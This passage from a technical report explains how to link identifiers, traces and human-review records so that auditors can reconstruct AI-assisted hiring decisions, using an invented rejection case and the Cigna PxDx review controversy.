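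*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that recording every relationship in an agent workflow with dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents produces a graph that is slow to query. As one remedy, it suggests keeping full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. In hiring, an auditor who only wants to connect the score, the review and the outcome needs just a few links for each application.

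### A minimal set for hiring

Four identifiers are enough for the invented case:

| Identifier | When it is created | System that creates it | Other systems that store it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | When the applicant applies | Applicant tracking system | Ranking tool and review screen |
| Session | When a period of work with the tool begins | Ranking tool | Review screen |
| Output | When the tool scores one application | Ranking tool | Review screen |
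| Review | When the recruiter opens the application | Review screen | Applicant tracking system |

The application identifier has to be created first, because the ranking tool cannot record a value that does not exist yet. Guda and colleagues create their case identifier in the first step of the workflow, before any model runs. Each system then has to pass the identifiers on with the work.

The output identifier should refer to one applicant's score. In the invented case, each run scored one application, so the run number, 8841, was specific enough. If a tool ranks 40 applicants in one run, linking records by run number would again produce the 1,600 pairs. The tool should also create a new output identifier whenever it rescores an application, while the application identifier stays the same.

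Once these links exist, an auditor can match the records of A-17 without the session identifier, which remains useful for finding everyone affected by a fault in one session. The vacancy and the applicant's identity can stay in the applicant tracking system, where the auditor can look up both using the application identifier. An employer whose agents act for several managers should add a delegation identifier, which the permissions system creates when a manager authorises the work.

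The values A-17 and S-310 are short to make the example readable, but real identifiers should be random. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry gained administrator access to a test restaurant on McHire, the platform McDonald's used for hiring. They submitted an application and saw that its number was above 64 million, according to Computing's *McDonald's AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants' details*. The numbers ran in sequence, so the researchers could open other applicants' chats and personal information by counting down. Communications of the ACM reports that the underlying flaw lets users reach records without authorisation. Random numbers would have made other applicants' records much harder to find, though they would not have fixed the flaw.

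A common choice is the UUID, a long-established 128-bit format intended to be unique across space and time. *Universally Unique IDentifiers (UUIDs)* (Davis, Peabody and Leach, 2024) sets out a revised standard for it. Separate companies can create UUIDs without first agreeing on who uses which numbers. The random version has 122 random bits, so even with 64 million identifiers in use, a single guess would have about a 1 in 10²⁹ chance of matching one.

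The identifier should also contain no information about the application. A value such as "R77-Smith" would disclose the applicant's name to every company that handled it and become misleading if the employer moved the application to another vacancy. Some UUID versions include the creation time, which can reveal when someone applied.

Hashing meaningful data, such as an email address, turns it into a fixed-length code but does not reliably hide it, because anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match. Kumar creates case identifiers by hashing the order numbers in a case, so the identifier changes if another order is added to the case. A random value can stay the same when the facts about the application change, although it may still count as personal data because the employer can look up whose it is.

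## Carrying the identifier through models, vendors and HR software

The identifiers for one hiring decision come from several systems, so each system has to send the ones it knows to the next. Suppose that the ranking tool in the invented case gets its scores from another company's language model. The work on application A-17 then passes between systems five times:

| From | To | Identifiers sent with the work | Identifiers the receiver creates |
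|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant tracking system | Ranking tool | Application A-17 | Session S-310, output 8841 |
| Ranking tool | Language model | Output 8841 | Response resp-62 |
| Language model | Ranking tool | Response resp-62 | None |
| Ranking tool | Review screen | A-17, S-310, 8841 | Review 5526 |
| Review screen | Applicant tracking system | A-17, 5526 | None |

Only the ranking tool has both A-17 and resp-62, so it has to store them together. The model's provider does not need the application number. An auditor can still trace the rejection to the provider's record, unless the ranking tool has deleted the entry that links them.

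The ranking tool should also keep A-17 in its own memory during the call and attach it to the score the model returns. This is safer than putting A-17 in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it, because a language model generates the identifier as text and can miscopy it. Miscopying is a particular risk if the tool sends 40 CVs in one request and gets back a list of 40 scores.

### The Trace Context header

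Much business software already passes one identifier along automatically. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, sets out how a program sends a trace identifier to the next program it calls. The identifier travels in an HTTP header, a labelled line that accompanies a web request but is separate from its content. The name of this header is `traceparent`, and one of the standard's examples has this value:

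`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

Hyphens separate the four fields:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the header format |
| Trace ID | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The whole trace, the same at every hop |
| Parent ID | `b7ad6b7169203331` | The operation that sent this request, different at every hop |
| Flags | `01` | The sender may have recorded its part of the trace |

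If the ranking tool receives this header and then calls the language model, it keeps the trace ID but replaces the parent ID with an ID for its own operation, such as `00f067aa0ba902b7`. If log entries include both values, an auditor can match entries by trace ID and use the parent ID to find the previous step.

A program that receives no header, or an invalid one, starts a new trace. For example, the letters in the header must be lower case, so a program that capitalizes them breaks the trace. The software keeps working, so people may not notice the break until an auditor looks for the missing half of the trace.

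The standard also defines a companion header, `tracestate`, in which tracing products can store up to 32 entries of their own. Neither header is suitable for A-17, because W3C forbids personal or otherwise sensitive information in both, and an application number may count as personal data.

### What baggage adds

Applications can send their own values in a separate header called `baggage`, which W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) defines. An employer's software could send this line with each request:

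`baggage: applicationId=A-17,sessionId=S-310`

Each program that receives the header should pass it on, so that a program several steps away can identify the application it is processing. The header only carries the value, so a developer still has to make each program read A-17 and write it to the log.

A platform that follows the standard must pass on all the baggage if the baggage has at most 64 entries and 8,192 bytes. If it exceeds either limit, the platform may drop entries of its choice. An employer with one or two identifiers is unlikely to reach the limits by itself, but other software may add entries to the same header.

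Baggage works best inside one organisation. W3C advises application owners to keep confidential information out of baggage, or to remove baggage from requests that cross a trust boundary, such as the one between an employer and a vendor. A cautious employer may therefore remove A-17 before the request reaches the ranking tool. A dedicated field in the request is a safer way to send A-17 to the vendor, because both companies can agree on what the field contains and who may see it.

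Baggage and the next version of Trace Context were still late drafts when W3C renewed the responsible group's mandate in August 2025. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists both as Candidate Recommendations.

### Names for the identifiers in AI logs

The headers carry identifiers between programs, and OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give them standard names in the logs. A conversation's identifier goes in the field `gen_ai.conversation.id`. According to OpenTelemetry, software should fill in this field when it already has an identifier for the conversation, for instance when the AI framework stores the chat history or the model's provider keeps the conversation on its servers. Otherwise, the application's developers can add one.

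A ranking tool that scores each CV in a separate call has no conversation to identify, so the field may well be empty. If the tool scores all 40 applicants in one conversation, the field behaves like a session identifier and produces the same false pairs. Either way, the developers need to add their own field for the job application. They should also turn on `gen_ai.response.id`, because it can lead to the provider's record of the same call.

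The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) says that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry told developers of existing tools to keep using the older conventions by default. This avoids breaking their customers' dashboards, but it also lets two vendors follow the conventions and use different names for the same fact. A search for the new name would miss entries recorded under the old one without producing an error.

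Names that a project invents cause more trouble. Drupal, widely used software for building websites, has an AI module that put conversation identifiers into tags with its own prefixes. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* reports that every dashboard or debugging tool had to interpret the prefixes and rebuild the grouping itself. Developers then introduced another prefix that none of the existing tools could read. The proposed fix is to use OpenTelemetry's field.

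### Passing the trace to an agent's tools

AI agents do much of their work by calling tools, such as one that changes an applicant's status. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its version of 28 July 2026 standardizes the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` for trace information in `_meta`, the field in each message reserved for metadata. These names let one trace follow a call from the application to the tool and on to whatever the tool calls next, according to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

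Some MCP software already sent trace information, and the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026) includes it under minor changes. The underlying proposal describes how to send this information but lets developers choose whether to do so, so an agent that sends none can still comply.

Agreeing on names matters because a small difference is enough to lose the trace. Adrian Cole proposed the same approach for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. In his example, one program writes `_meta.traceparent` while the other looks for `_meta.otel.traceparent`, so the receiving program ignores the trace information it was sent.

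The July version of MCP also removed the protocol's session header, as *MCP 2026-07-28*, an article by the software company noze, explains. Developers who want a session identifier now have to supply it from the application. An example in *Server Context*, part of MCP's Ruby documentation, puts a session identifier and a request identifier in `_meta`, where the tool can read them. A hiring agent could send A-17 the same way. MCP has no standard field for a job application, so the employer and the tool's developer would have to agree on a field name.

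### Queues and overnight batches

The W3C charter describes traces as "often broken" because a system along the way loses the trace information or starts a new trace. This commonly happens at queues, which store work until another program is ready for it. The web request that delivered the work may end hours before then, and its headers are lost with it, so the sending program has to copy the trace information and the application identifier into the stored message.

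Trace Context defines its format for web requests and leaves other kinds of message to separate specifications, which may be less mature. W3C's working group had planned to standardise some of these but dropped them from its 2025 charter. An employer that uses a message queue should check whether its queueing software preserves the identifier.

Overnight batch jobs also make it harder to trace individual applications. If 40 applications arrive during the day, each may have its own trace, but the job that scores them at 2 a.m. runs as one operation, and the `traceparent` header can hold only one parent. Some tracing tools can record links to several earlier traces, but it is more dependable to put the application identifier in every row of the batch file and have the job write one log entry per applicant, with a separate output identifier for each score.

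Opening the file in a spreadsheet program to check it can also damage identifiers, because the program may turn 00417 into 417 or round a long number. Identifiers that include letters usually avoid this.

### Retries

When a connection fails, the sender often can't tell whether the other system finished the work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires an agent whose response stream breaks to resend the request with a new request identifier. This keeps the two attempts distinct, but they look unrelated in a log that contains only request identifiers.

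The ranking tool should therefore write the application identifier on both attempts, and write the first entry before it makes the call, so that a failed attempt also leaves a record. If both attempts produce a score, the output identifier in the review event shows which score the recruiter saw.

### Sampling

Busy systems produce so much tracing data that operators often keep only a sample, such as one trace in 100. The last field of `traceparent` helps programs coordinate which traces to record. A value of `01` means the sender may have recorded the trace. The receiver should take this into account but may decide differently, for example because it is overloaded.

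If three parts of the ranking tool each independently keep a random 10% of their records, only one in 1,000 applications will have records from all three. If they instead select records by trace ID, they can all keep records for the same 10% of applications. To make this reliable, the next version of Trace Context lets a sender indicate that the last 56 bits of the trace ID are random, according to an OpenTelemetry update on sampling.

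Even perfectly coordinated sampling at 10% would, on average, keep complete traces for four of the 40 applicants and none for the rest. Some tools wait until a request ends and keep traces of slow or failed requests, but a recruiter may reject the applicant the next morning, long after the tool has discarded the trace of an ordinary, successful scoring run. The employer needs to record scores, reviews and outcomes in a log that isn't sampled.

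### Missing fields and manual copying

Some systems may also have no field for the identifier. If the applicant tracking system allows custom fields, the employer can add one for the review identifier. Otherwise, the employer can keep a separate link table with a row such as "A-17, 8841, 5526". The table is then part of the evidence, so the employer has to back it up and keep it for as long as the records it connects. Older tools may need code changes, as Guda and colleagues found when they retrofitted a lender's tools to carry a case identifier.

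The hardest gap to close occurs when a person copies information between screens. A recruiter might read a score of 58 in the ranking tool and type it into the applicant tracking system, with no header to carry the identifier across. The recruiter might mistakenly type 85 or enter the score under A-71. Even a correct copy becomes confusing if the tool later rescores the applicant at 66, because the typed number has no version or output identifier.

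The best fix is to remove the need to copy. A link in the applicant tracking system could open the ranking tool at A-17, and a button there could send the score back with its output identifier. If the recruiter still has to type something, it could be the output identifier plus a check character calculated from its other characters, so that the software can catch most typing errors. The entry should also be marked as manual, because an auditor should give it less weight than an automatic transfer.

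### Records split between companies

All these repairs are easier when one organisation controls every system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI agents for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs from systems that several organisations share under agreed rules. No organisation can impose controls on the whole of a shared system.

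AI-assisted hiring often has this problem even without agents. The employer has the outcome and the reason for it. The HR software vendor may have the score, the application number and the recruiter's clicks. The model's provider may have the prompt, the answer and the exact model that produced it. Punzi and colleagues warn that the employer may struggle to oversee the tool without information from the model's provider.

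Traces often stop at these boundaries. W3C allows a service to restart a trace so that an outside company can't link several requests to the same person, but it asks vendors to keep restarts to a minimum. A malicious caller could also deliberately reuse trace IDs and make the records unusable. A vendor can limit both risks and still preserve the link by creating its own trace ID and recording it alongside the incoming identifier in one entry.

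### An audit trail that works with partial information

Ojewale and colleagues at Brown University designed their audit trail on the assumption that no single organisation controls a language model's whole development and use. Companies may be unwilling or unable to share raw logs, so the January 2026 proposal lets them share signed pointers instead. Each pointer contains the address of a log store and the identifiers of a log and one event in it. The company can add non-sensitive facts, such as the model version or a file hash. An auditor can use the company's digital signature to check who issued the pointer and whether anyone has altered it.

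In the invented case, the model's provider could issue a pointer to its record of resp-62, along with the model version. The ranking tool would store the pointer next to A-17 and 8841. The employer's auditor could then confirm the version without seeing the prompt, and would know which record to request if the prompt mattered.

The signature shows that the provider vouches for the statement, but the provider could still have recorded the wrong version. A hash of the output would not replace the event identifier, because the outputs for all applicants who received only "58" would have the same hash.

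The proposal's standard entry has fields for the model, the dataset and the deployment, but none for a case or a session. An auditor could use it to find out, for example, which version was in use in March and who approved it. To answer questions about A-17, an employer would need to extend the entry. The proposal allows this through "profiles", which add required fields for a particular sector. A hiring profile could require application, output and review identifiers.

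Ojewale and colleagues also built a small open-source version in Python. It records training runs, approvals and calls to a deployed model in one file, which shows that developers can add such logging to common tools with little code. They did not test the exchange of pointers between companies, and they leave coordination among many organisations to future work. As another option, they suggest that a neutral party run a shared ledger. The auditor would then not have to approach each company separately, but all the companies would have to trust the ledger and pay for it.

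### What contracts should secure

Even a well-designed pointer is useless if the company holding the record refuses to open it or has already deleted it. The employer's contract with the HR software vendor should therefore cover at least the following:

- **Request identifiers.** The vendor stores the employer's application identifier with every output and returns its own output identifier. It also keeps the response identifier from the model's provider.
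- **Model versions.** The vendor records the model that actually answered. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, with `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as examples. It also cautions that the provider named in a log may not be the real one, because many services can be reached through the same interface.
- **Export of logs.** The employer can obtain the entries for one application, or for all of them, in a documented format that includes the identifiers. This right continues for a set period after the contract ends.

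The contract should also set time limits. If a vendor takes 20 days to export a log, for example, the employer will miss Colorado's 15-day deadline for answering an applicant's request for information. The companies also need to keep their records for the same length of time, because the chain breaks once any of them deletes its record.

The employer usually has no contract with the model's provider, so the vendor has to obtain the same terms from the provider. A small vendor may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company, but it can still save the response identifier, the model name and the answer as they arrive. The auditor will then have those records even if the provider later supplies nothing.

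### Tracing as an audit record

An employer would be mistaken to treat these existing traces as the audit record. Engineers use traces to find slow or failed requests, so they have good reason to discard traces of uneventful runs, such as the one that scored A-17. Traces may also omit the prompt and the answer, and they rarely cover the time a recruiter spends thinking between two clicks. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* adds that a log can list an agent's calls without recording why the system chose a particular provider.

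A trace is also the software's own record of its work. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a command in an agent's log does not prove that the computer ran it. Similarly, an entry in the ranking tool's log that it sent a score does not prove that the review screen displayed it. Their system compares an agent's records with separate observations of the computer's activity. Collecting these observations can add a lot of running time. In their tests on Linux, the most portable method made three workloads take 1.6 to 5.1 times as long.

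The case for building on tracing is still strong. Many systems already create trace IDs and pass them on, and an employer would struggle to persuade every vendor to support a private alternative. An exact identifier is also much better evidence than a guess based on timing. Wong and Chen tested a component that links a command to a running program only if exactly one candidate fits. It correctly made no link when it found several candidates, but when the right one was missing from the records, it could link the command to a wrong one that was the only match left. An auditor who matches scores to reviews by time runs the same risk whenever a record is missing.

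The employer can keep a separate, unsampled audit log and include the trace ID in each entry alongside the application, output and review identifiers. While the trace exists, the auditor can look up technical details in it, such as a failed first attempt or a document the tool retrieved. After the tracing system deletes the trace, the audit log still connects the score, the review and the rejection.

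## Recording human review so that it can be tied to a model output

If a review log contains only "approved by J. Smith", an auditor knows only that someone with that name approved something. The auditor can't tell whether J. Smith saw the score of 58 that the ranking tool gave application A-17, a later score of 66, or no score at all. J. Smith might have approved one rejection or a list of 40, and might not have had the power to do anything but approve.

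Some recent formats record little more. *Agentic process evidence* defines a signed record that links an AI coding agent's sessions to the code they produced. The record must name an accountable owner, but the list of human reviewers is optional and holds only logins or email addresses. The signature does not show whether a reviewer read the code. The paper's sample entries give the same address for the owner and the reviewer.

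Other logs don't identify the reviewer at all. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a startup that added logging to its product to prepare for the AI Act. The logs identified the customer organisation but not the person there who oversaw the output. To fix this, the startup would have had to change how users log in and what the system records about them, which might have raised privacy concerns.

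*Traccia* (2026), a governance platform built on OpenTelemetry, attaches the approval, the reviewer's identity and any comments to the trace of the model's run. An auditor can then link the approval to the output, but still needs to know what the reviewer saw and could do.

### The fields of an oversight event

The table shows a fuller oversight event for A-17. Suppose that the ranking tool recommends rejecting everyone who scores below 60.

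| Field | Entry for A-17 | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Review and application | 5526, A-17 | Which review this was, and of which application |
| Output and version | 8841, version 4.2 | Which score the recruiter reviewed |
| Display | Score 58, "not recommended", 16th of 40 | What the recruiter could see |
| Times | Shown 09:20:10, decided 09:20:16 | How long the recruiter had the output on screen |
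| Other material opened | None | What else the recruiter could have relied on |
| Reviewer and authority | Recruiter 12, may reject or invite | Whether the recruiter could depart from the output |
| Action | Rejected, as recommended | Whether the recruiter did depart from it |
| Reason | No forklift licence | Why the recruiter rejected the applicant |
| Changeable until | 18:00, when the rejection email goes out | Whether the recruiter could still change the decision |

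The display needs its own field because the review screen may change how the output looks. A score of 58 could appear as a red bar labelled "weak match", or at the bottom of a sorted list. The screen may also be out of date: if the tool rescores A-17 at 66 after the recruiter opens it, the recruiter still sees 58. The review software should save the identifier of the output on the screen rather than looking up the latest one when the recruiter clicks.

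The employer has to record this information during the review. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, participants considered a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Royce Priem pointed out that documentation written later cannot reconstruct what the clinician saw or whether it was still possible to intervene.

If the software records both when the output appeared and when the recruiter acted, the difference between the two times shows how long the review took. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard record for automated decisions that includes a "time to override", measured from the system's output to the human action. For A-17, the same calculation would give six minutes and 13 seconds, because the tool produced the score at 09:14:03. The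 application spent nearly all of that time waiting for the recruiter, who then took six seconds to review it. The six-second figure is also more reliable because both times come from the same clock, so a constant error in that clock does not affect it.

The list of other material could include the CV, a work sample or an interviewer's notes. An employer in Colorado may need this evidence to rebut the presumption that the score mattered. If the recruiter reads the CV in the applicant tracking system, that system has to log the access with the application identifier, or the review will appear to rest on the score alone. The field should also distinguish "none" from "not recorded".

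Auditors can check the fields against each other. For example, Recruiter 12 gave the lack of a forklift licence as the reason but opened only the score page. The page may have displayed each applicant's licences, or the recruiter may have picked a convenient reason from a list. The display field would help the auditor decide which.

### Authority, action and reason

A job title does not show what a reviewer was allowed to do. Solozobov's format records the reviewer's role and their level of authorisation for that type of decision. The review software should copy these permissions into the event, because an administrator may change them later.

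However, the permissions may not work as described. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that auditors take a real action and test whether the accountable role can reject it, change its scope, stop it, inspect the evidence and, if the organisation claims this is possible, reverse it. In hiring, an auditor could log in with a recruiter's permissions and try to invite a test applicant whom the tool had marked for rejection.

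The action field needs careful wording. Solozobov's list of human actions includes approval, rejection, modification, escalation and deferral. In hiring, "rejection" could mean rejecting either the applicant or the tool's advice. Recording both the tool's recommendation and the recruiter's decision avoids the ambiguity.

Solozobov's rules require the record of an override to identify the person who overrode the model and to contain the original output, the new one, the time and the reason. If nobody overrides the output, the record only has to state that no override occurred, so an employer could log the rejection of A-17 without identifying the recruiter. The employer could avoid this by recording the rejection as a separate human decision, which always requires an identified person and a reason.

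Asking for reasons only when reviewers disagree also makes agreeing quicker, which could discourage overrides. The employer could ask for a short reason either way. In the forum discussion, Mototsugu Shiraki argued that the reason should cover the alternatives considered, the parts of the AI output that the reviewer accepted and what remained uncertain. That much detail may be realistic for a difficult diagnosis, but a recruiter with 40 applications would probably start pasting the same text into each one. A short, specific reason such as "no forklift licence" is easier to check against the application.

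### Whether a person could have intervened

The last field in the table matters because an override button is of little use once a decision has taken effect. A recruiter who reviews the decision at 09:20 can still prevent the rejection if the email is due to go out at 18:00, but not if the tool sent it at 09:15. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the point after which intervention no longer works. *ComplianceAtlas* counts it as a defect if a reviewer cannot disregard, override and reverse an output within the time available, and checks each separately.

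*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives a general test of whether a record can answer a question like this. The test covers yes-or-no questions of fact about specific events and how they relate. It excludes questions that call for an evaluation or depend on many cases, such as whether a tool is fair.

Under Janssen's definition, a record *E* answers a question *D* if some procedure *f* can take the record and return the right answer, so that *f*(*E*) is the truth value of *D* in every case that the question covers. If two situations would leave identical records but have different true answers, no such procedure exists. The rejection of A-17 could fit either of these situations:

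| | Recruiter could intervene | Recruiter could not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the review log | Opened 09:20:10, rejected 09:20:16 | Opened 09:20:10, rejected 09:20:16 |
| Recruiter's permissions | Reject or invite | Confirm the tool's decision |
| Rejection email | Due at 18:00 | Sent at 09:15 |

An auditor who has only the review log must give the same answer in both situations, and would be wrong in one of them.

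Janssen concludes that a record can be used to answer a question of this kind only if it contains both a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the categories that matter legally, and the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority over what or which event came first.

The answer to "Was a human able to intervene?" depends on whether someone had both the authority to intervene and a usable period in which to do it. The record of A-17 therefore has to show that Recruiter 12 had the authority to override the tool on output 8841 before the email went out, and that the email ended the opportunity to intervene. Janssen's criterion does not prescribe a format, so the permissions could be in one system and the email in another, provided that the auditor can join them.

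Janssen claims only that these two elements are necessary. A record with both may still be incomplete, wrongly categorised or made in bad faith. It could also show that the recruiter had until 18:00 to change the decision but omit that they had 400 other applications to review by then.

The criterion could be criticized as trivial. If the answer depends on authority and timing, a record obviously has to contain them, and existing logs may already do so. Janssen acknowledges this objection and has designed an experiment to test it. Three panels of experts in fields such as auditing and data protection would answer the same questions about the same cases, and could reply "cannot determine". One panel would see only a log of actions, another would also see how the recorded items derived from each other, and the last would see both these relations and the legal categories. If the panel with the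 plain log did as well on questions about relations as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July 2026 version of the report contains no results because Janssen had not yet recruited the experts.

### Recording the interaction around the decision

An oversight event covers only one step in the work people and AI systems do together. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, argues that many serious failures happen because people are unclear about their roles, hand over too much, fail to exercise oversight or misunderstand the system, rather than because of one bad output. Logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors can miss these failures, a problem the paper calls the interaction-trace gap.

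The paper proposes a minimum schema to close the gap. Two of its terms, grounding and repair, come from research on communication. Grounding means making sure both sides understand the task the same way, and repair means correcting a misunderstanding. For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and Shadbolt (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who work on systems built on language models. They write that in many settings users have to diagnose misunderstandings, work out missing assumptions and repeatedly repair the system's responses.

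The table applies the schema to the invented hiring case:

| Item in the schema | Possible record in the hiring case |
|---|---|
| Authority transition | The ranking tool hands A-17 to Recruiter 12, who now has the decision |
| Declared and observed role | The provider describes the tool as advisory, but recruiters almost never depart from it |
| Oversight checkpoint | The recruiter must open an application before rejecting it |
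| Repair episode | The recruiter points out a qualification that the tool missed, and the tool rescores the application |
| Grounding signal | The recruiter confirms the job requirements that the tool is using |
| Final decision ownership | Recruiter 12 is responsible for the rejection |

An auditor who finds two scores for one application would see that the score rose, but would need a record of the repair to see that a recruiter had prompted the change.

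The paper illustrates the schema with an invented hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot. Such examples can show where the extra records would fit, but not whether they help auditors reach better conclusions.

The paper's legal argument is also open to question. It interprets Article 12 of the AI Act, on logging, as requiring records of more than system events when people and AI share high-risk work. Janssen claims only that a plain log may satisfy part of Article 12 and still fail to show that the human oversight in Article 14 was possible. This reading is closer to the text, since Article 12 does not mention roles, repairs or who owns a decision.

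### Measuring overrides and review times

One item in the schema, the tool's observed role, cannot come from a single review. An employer has to compare outputs with decisions across many applications. If each oversight event contains the output identifier, it can calculate at least three measures:

- **Override rate:** the number of reviewed outputs from which the reviewer departed, divided by the number reviewed.
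- **Time per review:** the time between the output appearing on the screen and the reviewer's decision.
- **Agreement by score band:** the share of decisions that followed the tool's recommendation, calculated separately for low, middling and high scores.

Suppose that the recruiter's decisions on the 40 applicants for vacancy R-77 look like this:

| Score | Applicants | Tool recommended | Recruiter agreed | Recruiter overrode | Median time |
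|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | 12 | Reject | 12 | 0 | 5 seconds |
| 40–59 | 14 | Reject | 13 | 1 | 6 seconds |
| 60–79 | 9 | Interview | 5 | 4 | 95 seconds |
| 80–100 | 5 | Interview | 5 | 0 | 20 seconds |

The recruiter overrode five of the tool's 40 recommendations (12.5%), but this overall rate may overstate how much independent judgement the recruiter applied to rejections. The recruiter overrode only one of the 26 recommendations to reject (4%), compared with four of the 14 recommendations to interview (29%). Applicants whom the tool marked for rejection had little chance of a different result, and the recruiter spent only about six seconds on most of their applications.

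If the employer counts outputs that nobody opened as agreement, the override rate will be too low. An escalated case needs its own category until someone decides it, because it is not yet an agreement or an override. If a recruiter rejects several applicants with one click, the employer should not divide the review time between them, because that would record short individual reviews that never took place.

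### Cigna's claim reviews

Review times have drawn public scrutiny in health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the US insurer Cigna used to refuse payment for some tests and treatments. PxDx compared each procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. Former employees told the reporters that Cigna's doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

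According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 refusals, or 0.2 seconds each. In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test and upheld the decision on appeal. An independent doctor then found that the test was medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

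Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the software matched codes and was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient was denied care, and that refusals through PxDx made up less than 1% of its claims. The statement did not give a different figure for how long the doctors spent.

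Becker's reports in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* that state insurance commissioners and members of Congress asked Cigna for more information, and that two Cigna members filed a class action in July 2023. A judge has since ruled partly in Cigna's favour, accepting its argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. An average over 300,000 refusals cannot show how Cigna handled one person's claim, so someone has to link that claim to the process that refused it.

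The lawsuit was still under way in August 2026, and Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026), a filing by both sides.

### How these measures can mislead

A fast review may be correct. If the job legally requires a forklift licence and the screen shows the applicant has none, six seconds is enough. Cigna's description of PxDx as simple code matching suggests a similar defence, although the vitamin D case shows that a test could be necessary even when the codes did not match. Auditors should compare review times with the difficulty of the decision and with what the reviewer had on screen.

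A slow review may be no more careful than a fast one, because a recruiter can open an application and then answer the phone. Software could track scrolling and mouse movements to detect this, but that would mean monitoring recruiters more closely, and movement does not prove that a recruiter is paying attention.

The override rate does not show whether the overrides were right. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They cite research in which overseers missed errors or introduced their own errors and biases. They describe oversight at its best as intervening when the AI is wrong and relying on it when it is right.

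Suppose two recruiters each review 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and each overrides ten, so both have an override rate of 10%. One recruiter overrides exactly the ten wrong recommendations and leaves no errors. The other chooses at random and would, on average, correct one wrong recommendation and overturn nine good ones. That leaves 18 errors, compared with ten if nobody had reviewed the recommendations.

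Employers can't easily tell which hiring recommendations were wrong, because they never see how rejected applicants would have done in the job. They could ask other recruiters to judge a sample of the same applications without seeing the scores. If recruiters who see the scores agree with the tool much more often than those who don't, the scores are probably influencing them.

Recruiters could also record their own view before the screen reveals the score. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend that survey researchers do the initial coding themselves, because an AI's version could anchor their judgement. Recording a view first takes more time, so an employer might require it only for borderline applications or a random sample.

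Reviewers who know the target can also meet it without reviewing any better. If the employer flags every review under 30 seconds, a recruiter can simply leave the page open longer. If the employer expects an override rate of at least 5%, the recruiter can change a few borderline cases. Targets can reward speed as well. ProPublica found that Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

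Even a diligent reviewer may get worse over time. Wu and colleagues warn that people lose the ability to check AI output unless their employer gives them enough substantive review work and exposure to AI failures. A falling override rate could therefore mean that the tool has improved or that the recruiters have stopped noticing its mistakes.

To find out which, an auditor may need to interview the reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends doing this and comparing their answers with the organisation's policies and logs. It counts a reviewer's inability to explain an approval as a finding in itself. With linked records, the auditor could choose some six-second rejections, show the recruiter the screen from each one again and ask what led to the decision.

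## Reconstructing a decision from its identifier

Once the systems share identifiers, an auditor can reconstruct the rejection of application A-17 in six steps:

1. Find the outcome in the applicant tracking system and take the application identifier from it.
2. Fetch every entry with that identifier from every log.
3. Put the entries in order.
4. Check whether any are missing.
5. Attach the versions of the model and of the employer's rules that applied at the time.
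6. State what the records leave unknown.

The auditor starts from the outcome because every rejected applicant has one. Starting from the inference log would miss applicants the employer rejected without a score.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends that before reading any records, the auditor settle the exact question, which records are needed to answer it, and who writes each of them. For A-17, the question might be whether a recruiter opened the application before the employer rejected it. The auditor would answer that from the review log and the applicant tracking system. Without this preparation, an auditor may drift towards whatever question can be answered from the surviving records.

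### Fetching and ordering the records of A-17

Suppose that the employer copies the entries from all three logs into one table, `events`. Suppose also that the applicant tracking system logged the moment it sent the CV to the ranking tool. A short database query then carries out the second step:

```sql
SELECT entry, time, refers_to
FROM events
WHERE application = 'A-17'
ORDER BY time;
```

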